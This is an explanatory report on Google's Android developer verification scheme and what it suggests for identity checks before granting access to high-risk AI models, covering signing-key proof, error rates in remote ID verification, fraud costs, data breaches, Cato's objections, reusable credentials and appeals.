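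Google's *Android developer verification* describes the aim as linking real people and organisations to their apps. Google already removes harmful apps, but their developers can return under another name, which identity verification should make harder. The rules apply to certified devices, which ship with Google's services. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate from F-Droid that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China. F-Droid is an independent store for open-source apps and a leading opponent of the scheme.

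### Documents for people and organisations

Suppose Harrow Lane has an Android app that displays readings from its laboratory instruments, and customers download it from the company's website. If Petrie published it as an individual, she would give her legal name and address, show a government ID, and confirm her email address and phone number by entering codes. An organisation must provide more, according to Google's *Verify your Android developer identity information*.

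| What Harrow Lane supplies | Who creates the record | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| D-U-N-S number | Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company | Whether the company has an entry in a commercial database |
| Official company document | A public body or business registry | Whether the company exists |
| Government ID of someone authorised to act for the company | The state | Whether that person exists |
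| Website, linked through Google's Search Console | Harrow Lane | Who controls the website |

A D-U-N-S number is a nine-digit identifier that Dun & Bradstreet assigns to an organisation. It is free, but Google's *Required information to create an Android Developer Console account* says that getting one can take 30 days. Government bodies, and organisations in places Dun & Bradstreet does not serve, can ask for another method. Google makes no other exceptions for organisation accounts.

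The name on the company document must match the Dun & Bradstreet profile. If Dun & Bradstreet took the name from Harrow Lane's own request for a D-U-N-S number, the match adds little to the evidence from the document. Google also lists no separate document proving that the person with the ID is authorized to act for the company.

The website check gives some protection against impersonation. If a different Google account registered the site, Google asks the site's registered owner to approve linking it to the applicant's account. A thief who had Harrow Lane's papers and named its real website would therefore alert Harrow Lane. He could still buy a similar domain and approve his own request.

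### Proof by signing key

Every Android app has a package name, such as com.example.app, and a digital signature. The developer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public certificate. Android normally accepts an update only if it is signed with the same key as the installed version, so a developer may keep one key for the whole life of an app.

To register an existing app, Harrow Lane would follow the steps in Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*.

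1. It enters the package name and the certificate's fingerprint, a short code that identifies the certificate.
2. Google gives it a snippet of text that belongs only to its developer account.
3. It puts the snippet in a file inside the app, signs the app with the private key and uploads it.
4. Google checks the signature and links the app to the account.

The snippet prevents a thief from using a downloaded copy of Harrow Lane's published app as proof. The copy already carries a valid signature, but it would not contain the snippet for the thief's account, and inserting the snippet would invalidate the signature. Only someone who can use the private key can create a new valid signature. Harrow Lane can do this without sending Google the key.

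A copied passport does not help someone pass this test, because nothing printed in it can be used to produce the signature. Passing the test also does not establish the signer's name.

| Applicant | Identity check | Signing test |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a good forgery of Petrie's passport | May pass | Fails |
| Petrie, after losing the private key | Passes | Fails |
| Former contractor who kept a copy of the key | Passes under his own name | Passes |

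Google treats the signature as proof of legitimate ownership, but the contractor's signature would prove only that he has the key. If he applied before Harrow Lane did, Google might well register the company's app to him. A signing key can be an ordinary file, so several people may hold copies. Copying is much harder with the hardware keys that OpenAI requires for some sign-ins.

Petrie's case is harsh on an honest developer. Google's *Frequently asked questions* warns that developers who lose a signing key will be unable to register their packages, so she would probably have to publish the app under a new package name and persuade her customers to switch. But if Google let her recover the old name by showing her passport, the thief with the forgery could try the same thing.

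The signing test covers only package names already in use. For a new one, Google's *Register package names with the Android Developer Console API* requires the public certificate but no proof that the developer holds the private key. This is reasonable, since a new app has no users for an impostor to target. But the test would not stop a thief who passed the identity check as Petrie from publishing a new malicious app in her name.

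Sometimes an app store holds the signing key and signs apps for the developer. The store can then complete the test on the developer's behalf, so the result is only as reliable as the store's check on who controls the developer's account.

If two developers have used the same package name with different keys, Google gives priority to the key behind more than half of all known installs. For example, if one key accounts for 1,000 installs and the other for 100, the first developer can register the name, and the second must choose another name or justify an exception. If no key has a majority, any key with at least 50 installs qualifies. Install counts are good corroboration because developers do not write them, though someone with enough phones could inflate a small count.

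### What took effect in 2026

Google (2025) announced that the scheme would cover every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand from September 2026. It opened verification to all developers in March 2026 and began enforcement in those four countries on 30 September, but by then it had narrowed the first phase to seven stores: Google Play and the stores of Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi.

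The rules therefore did not yet apply to Harrow Lane's customers, who sideload the app, meaning they install it from a website instead of a store. Developers on Google Play had a stricter deadline. According to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), they had to register all their Play apps by 30 September or face removal from the store worldwide. Google registers most of these apps automatically.

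A full account for distributing apps outside Google Play costs $25. Google says the fee helps cover administration and investment in protecting users, and compares it to the $25 that Google Play charges.

Google says in its developer guide that it will extend verification to all apps on certified devices worldwide in 2027. Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026) reports that the expansion will start in January with the same seven distributors and reach every other source, including sideloading, over the following months. UA.News' *Google to verify Android app developers worldwide from January 2027*, citing a report by Ars Technica, reports that the system should be fully operational by 1 March.

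Some exemptions will remain. A company can install unregistered apps on devices it manages, because its own administrators have vetted them. Google also exempts developers in sanctioned countries so they can keep distributing apps there, but the scheme does not protect users in those countries.

### Students, hobbyists and experienced users

Suppose Jonas Pell, the student, writes an app for his classmates. He can open a free limited distribution account and share any number of apps with up to 50 devices. Each classmate has to accept an invitation, through a link or a QR code, before installing anything. Google launched these accounts in August 2026 with a limit of 20 devices and raised it in November.

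Google's *Register for limited distribution on Android devices* requires no government ID from Pell. He still needs a Google account with two-step sign-in, a contact email address, and a payments profile with his legal name and address. The account is therefore lightly checked, but it identifies a developer who answers truthfully. A developer could give a false name, in which case the device limit would do more than the identity record to contain the harm.

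Google's "advanced flow" also lets experienced users install apps from developers who have not verified at all. The user turns on developer mode, confirms that nobody is coaching them, restarts the phone and signs in again. After waiting 24 hours, they confirm the change with a fingerprint, face or PIN. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely, but Android still shows a warning at each installation.

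The wait exists because scammers often keep a victim on the phone and rush them into installing malware. Restarting the phone ends the call, and a day gives the victim time to ask someone else. There is no wait for people who connect the phone to a computer and install through Android Debug Bridge, a tool for programmers.

### Google's evidence on malware

Google's best-known figure is that malware is 90 times more prevalent from sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to *Android developer verification*, daily.dev's summary of Google's March 2026 announcement. The summary does not describe Google's method, including whether it counted apps or installs, over what period, and what it classed as malware, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

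A ratio also doesn't show the absolute risk. If, for illustration, one in 100,000 installs from Google Play were malicious, 90 times that rate would still be fewer than one in 1,000. That could mean a great many victims across all Android phones, but nearly all sideloaded installs would be harmless.

Even if the 90-times figure is accurate, it does not show how much identity checks help, because Google Play also screens apps differently from the open web, and criminals may prefer websites because nobody inspects what they upload. A better test would compare infections before and after enforcement, in countries with and without the rules. The first phase can provide little of this evidence because it left out sideloading, the source the figure is about. No results from the four countries are publicly known.

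Google also reports that registered apps make up over 99% of Android installs worldwide, which suggests that most users will notice little. The figure does not show how many developers have unregistered apps, since one popular game can have more installs than thousands of small apps combined.

### F-Droid and the case against central registration

F-Droid offers about 4,600 open-source apps, according to Hauck in *F-Droid vor dem Aus*. Volunteers write many of them. F-Droid reviews the public source code, builds the app and signs it with F-Droid's own key. This fits badly with a scheme in which each developer is supposed to hold the key to their own app.

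It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* explains why F-Droid sees no workable way to comply. F-Droid will not compel volunteers to identify themselves to Google, and registering the apps itself would give it a kind of exclusive ownership of other people's work. For example, under Google's rule on installs, if 8,000 of an app's 10,000 installs came from F-Droid, F-Droid's key would have priority, and the volunteer who wrote the app would have to justify using the app's name.

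F-Droid board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called the scheme a "choke point" that could end F-Droid as people know it, according to TechRepublic's *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*. The advanced flow makes a complete shutdown less certain, because determined users could still install F-Droid's apps after a day's wait. Casual users may not bother, so the volunteer project could still lose much of its audience.

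Keep Android Open, a campaign against the scheme, objects to the fee, the ID and the need to accept Google's terms. It also claims that nobody will be able to develop Android apps without registering. That overstates the rule, since programmers can still test and share unregistered apps through the exempt routes. Its argument about central power is stronger. Cybernews' *Google faces backlash over Android lockdown plans* reports the campaign's point that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google could restrict or remove it for the developers who rely on it without updating Android.

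Google responds to concerns about anonymity by saying it must balance developers' privacy against users' safety. It does not publish the contact details it verifies, so a developer can stay unknown to the public. That may not reassure a developer whose government could demand the records from Google. Such a developer could rely on the advanced flow instead, but would reach only users willing to go through it.

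Google has made concessions. Biometric Update's *Google launches early access for app developer identity verification* reports that in November 2025, after students and hobbyists complained, Google promised a lighter route for sharing apps with a few devices. Google gave details of the advanced flow in March 2026, then limited the first phase to participating stores. It also published a guide for open-source registries and built tools that let a store register apps for developers who authorise it. These tools reduce paperwork, but developers still need a verified account, the requirement F-Droid's volunteers object to.

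### What would work for AI models

An AI company could adopt the signing test. If Harrow Lane registered a public certificate and signed each request with its private key instead of sending an API key, someone who intercepted a request would not obtain the private key. The AI company would then have better evidence that the requests came from someone who could use that key.

It would still not know whose requests they were, because Harrow Lane could act as a reseller and sign other people's requests as well as its own. An app keeps its package name and signature as it spreads, so an investigator who finds malware on one phone can trace it to the registered developer. A model's answer usually carries no such identifier once someone copies the text elsewhere.

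Lighter tiers would also work for AI companies, though with different limits. A cap of 50 devices makes sense for Pell's app because a harmful app mostly hurts the people who install it. A single answer from a virus-design model could endanger people who never used it, so an AI company would do better to limit what an unverified user can ask the model to do. The advanced flow transfers least well, since an Android user who waits a day and accepts the warning is mainly risking their own phone.

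## What stronger checks catch and whom they turn away

An AI company that adds an identity check will stop some false applicants and reject some honest ones. It often cannot tell the two groups apart afterwards, because its records can show the same failed result for a forger and for a customer with a bad camera. The number of each it rejects depends on how common false applicants are and on whether its checks tend to be wrong about the same applicants.

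### A worked example

Suppose 100,000 people apply for accounts and 1,000 of them are lying about who they are. Each check catches 60% of the false applicants and wrongly rejects 3% of the honest ones. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

One check catches 600 false applicants and rejects 2,970 honest ones. If the company adds a second check, and its errors are unrelated to the first's, the second check catches 60% of the remaining 400 false applicants, or 240, and rejects 3% of the remaining 96,030 honest ones, or about 2,881. The first check rejects about five honest applicants for each false one it catches, while the second rejects about 12 because the first has already removed most of the false applicants.

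A second check can also cost money and achieve nothing. If two services read the same passport photograph with the same software, they will accept the same forgeries and reject the same honest people. Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes.

| Arrangement | False applicants caught, of 1,000 | Honest applicants rejected, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 600 | 2,970 |
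| Two independent checks | 840 | 5,851 |
| Two checks with the same evidence and errors | 600 | 2,970 |
| Second check only for a high-risk tier | 696 | 3,104 |
| One check, with one retry | 360 | 89 |
| Two independent checks, with one retry at each | 590 | 178 |

The high-risk row assumes that 5,000 people apply for a restricted model and that 400 of them are false applicants. Adding the second check reduces the number of false applicants who get access from 160 to 64, but it also rejects 134 more honest ones. That is about 1.4 honest people rejected for each additional false applicant caught, compared with 12 across all applicants. The lower ratio depends on false applicants being more common in this tier. If they made up 1% of it, as they do of all applicants, the ratio would again be 12 to one, although the second check would still reject only about 144 more honest people.

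In the retry rows, every failure is assumed to be bad luck, such as glare on a card, so a second attempt lets nearly all honest applicants through but also gives each forger another chance. Two checks with retries catch almost as many false applicants as one check without retries, and reject far fewer honest people. In practice, many failures have other causes. If the software cannot read Petrie's passport, she may fail every time, and a forger can come back with a better forgery.

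Appeals can help people like Petrie. Suppose that after two checks without retries, a human reviewer restores 90% of the honest people who appeal and wrongly admits 10% of the false applicants who do. If everyone rejected appealed, 585 honest people would remain rejected and the company would still keep out 756 false applicants. Reviewing the 6,691 appeals at 20 minutes each would take about 2,230 hours. If only half of the rejected honest people appealed, 3,218 would remain rejected.

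### Honest people in the GSA study

A 3% rejection rate is optimistic for many commercial products. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's Login.gov sign-in service, recruited about 4,000 people to test remote identity checks. GSA chose this number to represent five racial and ethnic groups equally, according to its *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analysed results from 3,991 participants. Each person used their own phone to photograph an identity card and their own face for each of five products, in random order. The products checked the document, compared the two faces and tested for liveness, meaning signs that a living person was in front of the camera instead of a photograph or mask. The researchers counted every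 rejection of a genuine person as an error, whichever step caused it.

The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine participants. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. At the best product's rate, the company in the example would reject 10,395 honest applicants with its first check. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not retake a bad photograph as a real applicant might. But the analysis left out people who gave up before trying all five products, and they may have had the most trouble.

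One product rejected Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones unusually often, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants unusually rarely. To decide what was unusual, Fatima and colleagues resampled their data many times and calculated how much a group's rate might differ from the average by chance. For the best product, the margin was 4.5 percentage points, so a group that it rejected 14.9% of the time, over 40% more often than average, would still count as fairly treated. The researchers call such a product equitable, but it is safer to conclude that they found no difference large enough to rule out chance.

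NIST's limit is tighter. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, NIST allows no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the whole population's. With an average of 10.5%, the limit would be about 13.1%. The comparison is rough because NIST's limit applies to biometric matching, while the GSA figures cover the whole process.

Jay Meier of FaceTec, which sells face-checking software, criticizes GSA's choice of products in Biometric Update's *GSA biometrics evaluation raises scope and purpose questions ahead of pilot*. He complains that GSA tested firms that assemble identity services, often from other companies' parts, and left out the makers of the biometric software. His point matters for comparing face-matching software, but an AI company usually buys an assembled service, and its applicants have to get through all of it.

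In *Identity Verification*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, Cruz Cain (2026) told a House subcommittee that GSA needed to address fraud threats and technical issues with its own system.

### Forged cards and borrowed faces

GSA's study did not measure how well the products catch fraud. The research arm of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested this separately for each step. Nextgov's *DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy* (2025) reports that DHS considered more than 3,000 combinations of a document checker, a face matcher and a liveness test. Only 5% of them let genuine people through at least 90% of the time. Small errors add up over three steps, so each step must pass about 96.5% of genuine people for 90% to pass overall (0.965³ ≈ 0.9).

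In an earlier round of tests, DHS tried 12 document checkers on 1,000 real identity cards and 1,000 fakes. It withheld the detailed error rates because they were so high that publishing them might have helped criminals. It published more about seven checkers it tested in its 2025 round on cards from Maryland and California and forgeries from a government laboratory.

FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026) defines the false accept rate as the share of fake documents that a system confirms as genuine, and the false reject rate as the share of genuine documents that it refuses. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact figures for the two strongest entries, and its *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives figures for the weakest.

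| Document checker | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| An anonymous system | Over 10% | Over 97% |

The anonymous system passes fewer than 3% of genuine cards but more than 10% of fakes, so a pass should make a provider more suspicious of the document. Only Microblink's system met DHS's minimum standard for both kinds of error. Incode's would suit a provider that mainly wants to avoid rejecting genuine customers, as long as another check catches the fakes.

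If all 1,000 false applicants in the example used forgeries like those in the test, Microblink's system would catch about 991 of them. But it is not designed to reject genuine cards. If only 300 used forgeries, and the rest had recruited or deceived real people with real documents, it would catch about 297 and still reject around 3,100 honest applicants. The test results also come from two American states, while an AI company receives identity documents from all over the world.

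Face matching did better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum standards, though three failed to match more than half of genuine pairs. The median system's error rate rose 11-fold when impostors were demographically similar to their victims. This higher rate is more relevant to a thief who can choose among stolen passports, since he would pick one from a man of about his own age. Shufti, one of the best performers, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such attempts, or one in 5,000. That rate assumes the thief shows his own face, so a provider still needs the liveness test to stop him from showing the camera a picture of the victim.

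### People the software cannot process

In DHS's earlier liveness tests, 660 volunteers used systems that ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, and others that work from an ordinary picture. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the systems requiring an action had error rates of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for people aged 46 and over. The picture-based systems were more consistent, and the median one made no errors with genuine users. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack, so a provider can get a secure system without choosing one that is difficult to use.

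Blind people may be unable to line up a card or their face with a camera. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a paper on identity checks in American government services, explains that many people who could not verify online with the Social Security Administration would have to visit a field office. That trip can be hard for a disabled person, but people applying to OpenAI or Anthropic don't have even that option, because neither company has local offices where an applicant could show a passport to a clerk.

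Others have no identity document. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official identification. Many of them are children, and few are likely to apply for a restricted AI model soon, so the number overstates the immediate effect on AI companies. More applicants probably have a document that a particular service does not support or that their camera cannot capture. A researcher without an institution may still face a harder question about his work after passing the identity check.

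Some failures come from the checking process rather than the document or the person. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a forum thread from the start of OpenAI's organisation checks, one user's blurry photograph of a driving licence failed, and the site then kept producing the same expired link. Another user contacted Persona and was told to ask OpenAI, whose support team had not answered for days. As with the later complaints about Daybreak, the thread doesn't show how common these problems were.

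Arun Vemury, who directed the DHS tests, warns that people tend to assume a rejected applicant was a fraudster. Some applicants give up because the process is tiresome, and a provider may count them as prevented attacks. In the worked example, a provider using two independent checks could truthfully report 6,691 rejections, but 87% of those rejected would be honest people.

### The price of getting through

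Even a check that determined criminals can beat may be worthwhile if it makes false accounts more expensive. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, launched in 2025, tracks what sellers charge to verify fake accounts by text message. Prices range from around ten cents an account in some countries to several dollars in others. If each phone code cost 25 cents, for example, verifying the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February would have cost $6,000, which is trivial for an AI developer.

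Sellers can offer such prices because they control phone numbers in bulk. An opinion article in Observer describes a Lithuanian police case involving about 75,000 active SIM cards registered under false or recycled identities. A text message to any of these numbers would confirm that somebody had the SIM card, but the registered name would be wrong.

A passport and live selfie cost more to fake or rent. If a seller charged $50 for an account that had passed both checks (another invented figure), 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million, but one would still cost only $50. Identity checks should therefore hinder networks that need thousands of accounts more than they hinder an attacker who needs one account with dangerous functions. Against that attacker, evidence about authority and continuing control matters more than another document.

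### Copies that leak

Every check that collects a passport creates a copy that could be stolen. Observer cites the 2025 breach of Tea, an app for women, in which a publicly accessible database exposed passports and personal information. Replacing a passport after a leak takes time and money, and people cannot change their face as they would a password.

In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The attackers claimed to have more than two million, which Discord disputed. Discord's figure is an estimate of how many users might be affected, not proof that the attackers copied 70,000 documents. Many of these users had sent their IDs to appeal decisions about their age. Appealing to a human reviewer can correct an error, but it may also place another copy of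 a passport with another contractor.

Developers in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* feared that Persona might go bankrupt, be attacked or pass their data to other companies. These were predictions and readings of its privacy policy, and none of the developers reported that their documents had leaked. They were right that the verification company becomes another place from which an ID can leak.

### Cato's eight premises

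The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against KYC mandates for most uses of AI. It lists eight premises that such a mandate needs and disputes seven. The replies below make the best case for a narrower policy, in which developers check only applicants for high-risk access.

1. *Americans may generally trade freely and decide what records to keep.* Cato accepts this as the starting point. A narrow policy would leave it in place for nearly all customers.
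2. *Some kinds of transaction carry a higher risk of crime.* Cato doubts that regulators could separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work. It expects them to cover too much, which would drive useful firms out of the field. A developer can avoid much of this by classifying its products instead of its customers' tasks. OpenAI's Daybreak does this by requiring separate approval for its most capable cybersecurity models.
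3. *Other remedies are unavailable or inadequate.* Cato wants governments to test heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity first. These could all help, but a penalty requires a culprit whom somebody can identify and reach. A developer with a dangerous model also has to decide whom to admit before governments finish such experiments. If it cannot check applicants, the safest choice is to refuse everybody.
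4. *Knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement.* Cato points to American bank reporting, which in one year cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the tax authority. That is about 100,000 reports for each investigation. The comparison leaves out other agencies' investigations and any crimes that the rules deterred. A check before access also has a different purpose, since it can succeed by keeping an attacker out without anyone opening an investigation.
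5. *Providers can detect precisely when a risky customer is acting.* Cato imagines a hospital's security tester and a ransomware gang sending the same request to map a network. A provider could tell them apart only by knowing more about them, and the gang would lie. Cato concludes that KYC would "filter for candor, more so than criminality". This is a strong objection to questionnaires, but less so to independent records. The provider could call the hospital and ask whether it hired the tester. It could do this for a few hundred applicants but not for millions, which is a good reason to keep the tier small.
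6. *Providers will collect only what they need and will not misuse it.* Cato warns that logs of cybersecurity work would give a thief a map of companies' weak points, and that researchers would stop asking questions if they knew someone was recording them. A smaller tier means fewer records, but each one may be more sensitive because its members do the most dangerous work. Short retention would reduce this risk without removing it. Of Cato's objections, this one does the most damage to the narrow policy.
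7. *Detection leads to enforcement.* Cato notes that American subpoenas carry little weight in some countries. A provider needs no subpoena to close an account, although Anthropic's experience shows how quickly an operator can return under another name.
8. *Enforcement serves the common interest.* Cato fears that agencies would pursue start-ups instead of difficult foreign cases, and that the rules would protect large AI companies from competition. Checks that developers adopt themselves would give agencies no new powers. They would still burden small customers, since a firm with four staff may have to gather as much paperwork as one with 4,000.

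Cato makes an exception for a developer that gives a small set of partners early access to its most capable systems. The two positions therefore overlap, and the remaining dispute is over how many people a high-risk tier should cover. Daybreak already admits individuals as well as companies. If developers restrict each new model and never relax the rules for older ones, a policy designed for a few dozen partners could eventually apply to most serious users.

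### Checking less, or checking once

Tiers are the simplest way to reduce the burden, because they spare most people the stricter check. Google's exemption for hobbyists is one example.

A reusable credential could spare people who do need a check from repeating it. One body would check Vane's identity and give him a signed digital record that several AI companies accept. At the same 3% error rate, five independent checks would wrongly reject 14% of honest applicants at least once. One reusable check would wrongly reject 3%, but it would shut them out of all five companies.

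If five companies run separate checks that each catch 60% of false applicants, the average false applicant gets into two of them. If the companies instead accept a reusable credential whose issuer also catches 60%, the average is still two, but 40% of false applicants get into all five and the rest get into none. Because all five companies would rely on one decision, the issuer would need to be better than any of the checks it replaced. It would also need to be able to cancel stolen credentials quickly.

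### Proving one fact at a time

A reusable credential does not have to reveal everything in it. For example, Lena Orrin, the virologist, could use one to show that she has biosafety training without sending her passport or date of birth.

1. The university combines each fact about her with a different random number and turns the result into a short code. The calculation is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse.
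2. It signs the list of codes and sends Orrin the list, the facts and the random numbers.
3. When an AI company asks about her training, her phone sends that one fact, its random number and the signed list.
4. The company repeats the calculation and looks for the resulting code in the list. A match shows that the university vouched for the fact, and the company cannot read the others.

The signed list would look the same each time, so two companies could compare their copies and see that they shared a customer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by proving mathematically that Orrin has a validly signed fact without showing the signature. Loeb & Loeb's *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm commentary, contrasts this with classic verification, such as showing a driving licence or relying on a bank's customer records.

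Greater privacy makes some kinds of abuse harder to find. A company that cannot recognise Orrin cannot tell whether she has opened one account or 50. Her phone could solve this by calculating a customer code from the company's name and a secret in the credential. The code would stay the same at one company, so a ban would last, but would differ between companies. American security agencies recommend that providers compare records of a network that spreads its work among them, and the different codes would make this harder.

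Investigators would also have no name to start from after an attack, unless the issuer kept one and a court could order its release. Orrin could still unlock her phone for somebody else. The proof would show that the credential was genuine and contained the right fact, but not that she would be the one writing the requests.

### Deleting documents and hearing appeals

A provider could also delete the documents soon after checking them. In the GSA study, the verification companies had to erase all data within 24 hours of each transaction. One user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* argued that OpenAI's check broke an Oregon law that forbids a business from storing what it reads when it swipes a driving licence to verify a customer's identity. That is doubtful, because the law defines swiping as passing the card through a device that reads its magnetic strip or bar code, and a photograph may not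 count.

Deleting ID records makes bans harder to appeal. When Anthropic reviews a ban, it can consult the ID records that Persona holds, but it could not if Persona had erased them the next day. One compromise would be to delete the images after a short appeal period and keep only the result, the date and the kind of document. An applicant who missed the deadline would have to send the document again. Observer recommends confidential computing, in which a protected part of a processor examines the document while staff and cloud operators cannot see it. This would help against dishonest insiders, but a reviewer hearing an appeal may need to see the document.

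Appeals work best when the reviewer can get evidence the software lacked. A reviewer who looks at the same blurry photograph again may only repeat the mistake. The reviewer could hold a video call or, as Fatima and colleagues suggest for the automated checks, compare the identity card with the records of the authority that issued it. NIST's trusted referees are a model for handling cases where people have unusual identity documents.

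Many honest people will never appeal, so a provider cannot measure its mistakes by counting successful appeals. It could instead choose 200 rejected applicants at random each month, offer them a free human review and record how many prove genuine. It could also submit test applications with known forgeries, as GSA's researchers did to check that vendors had not tuned their products to accept everyone.
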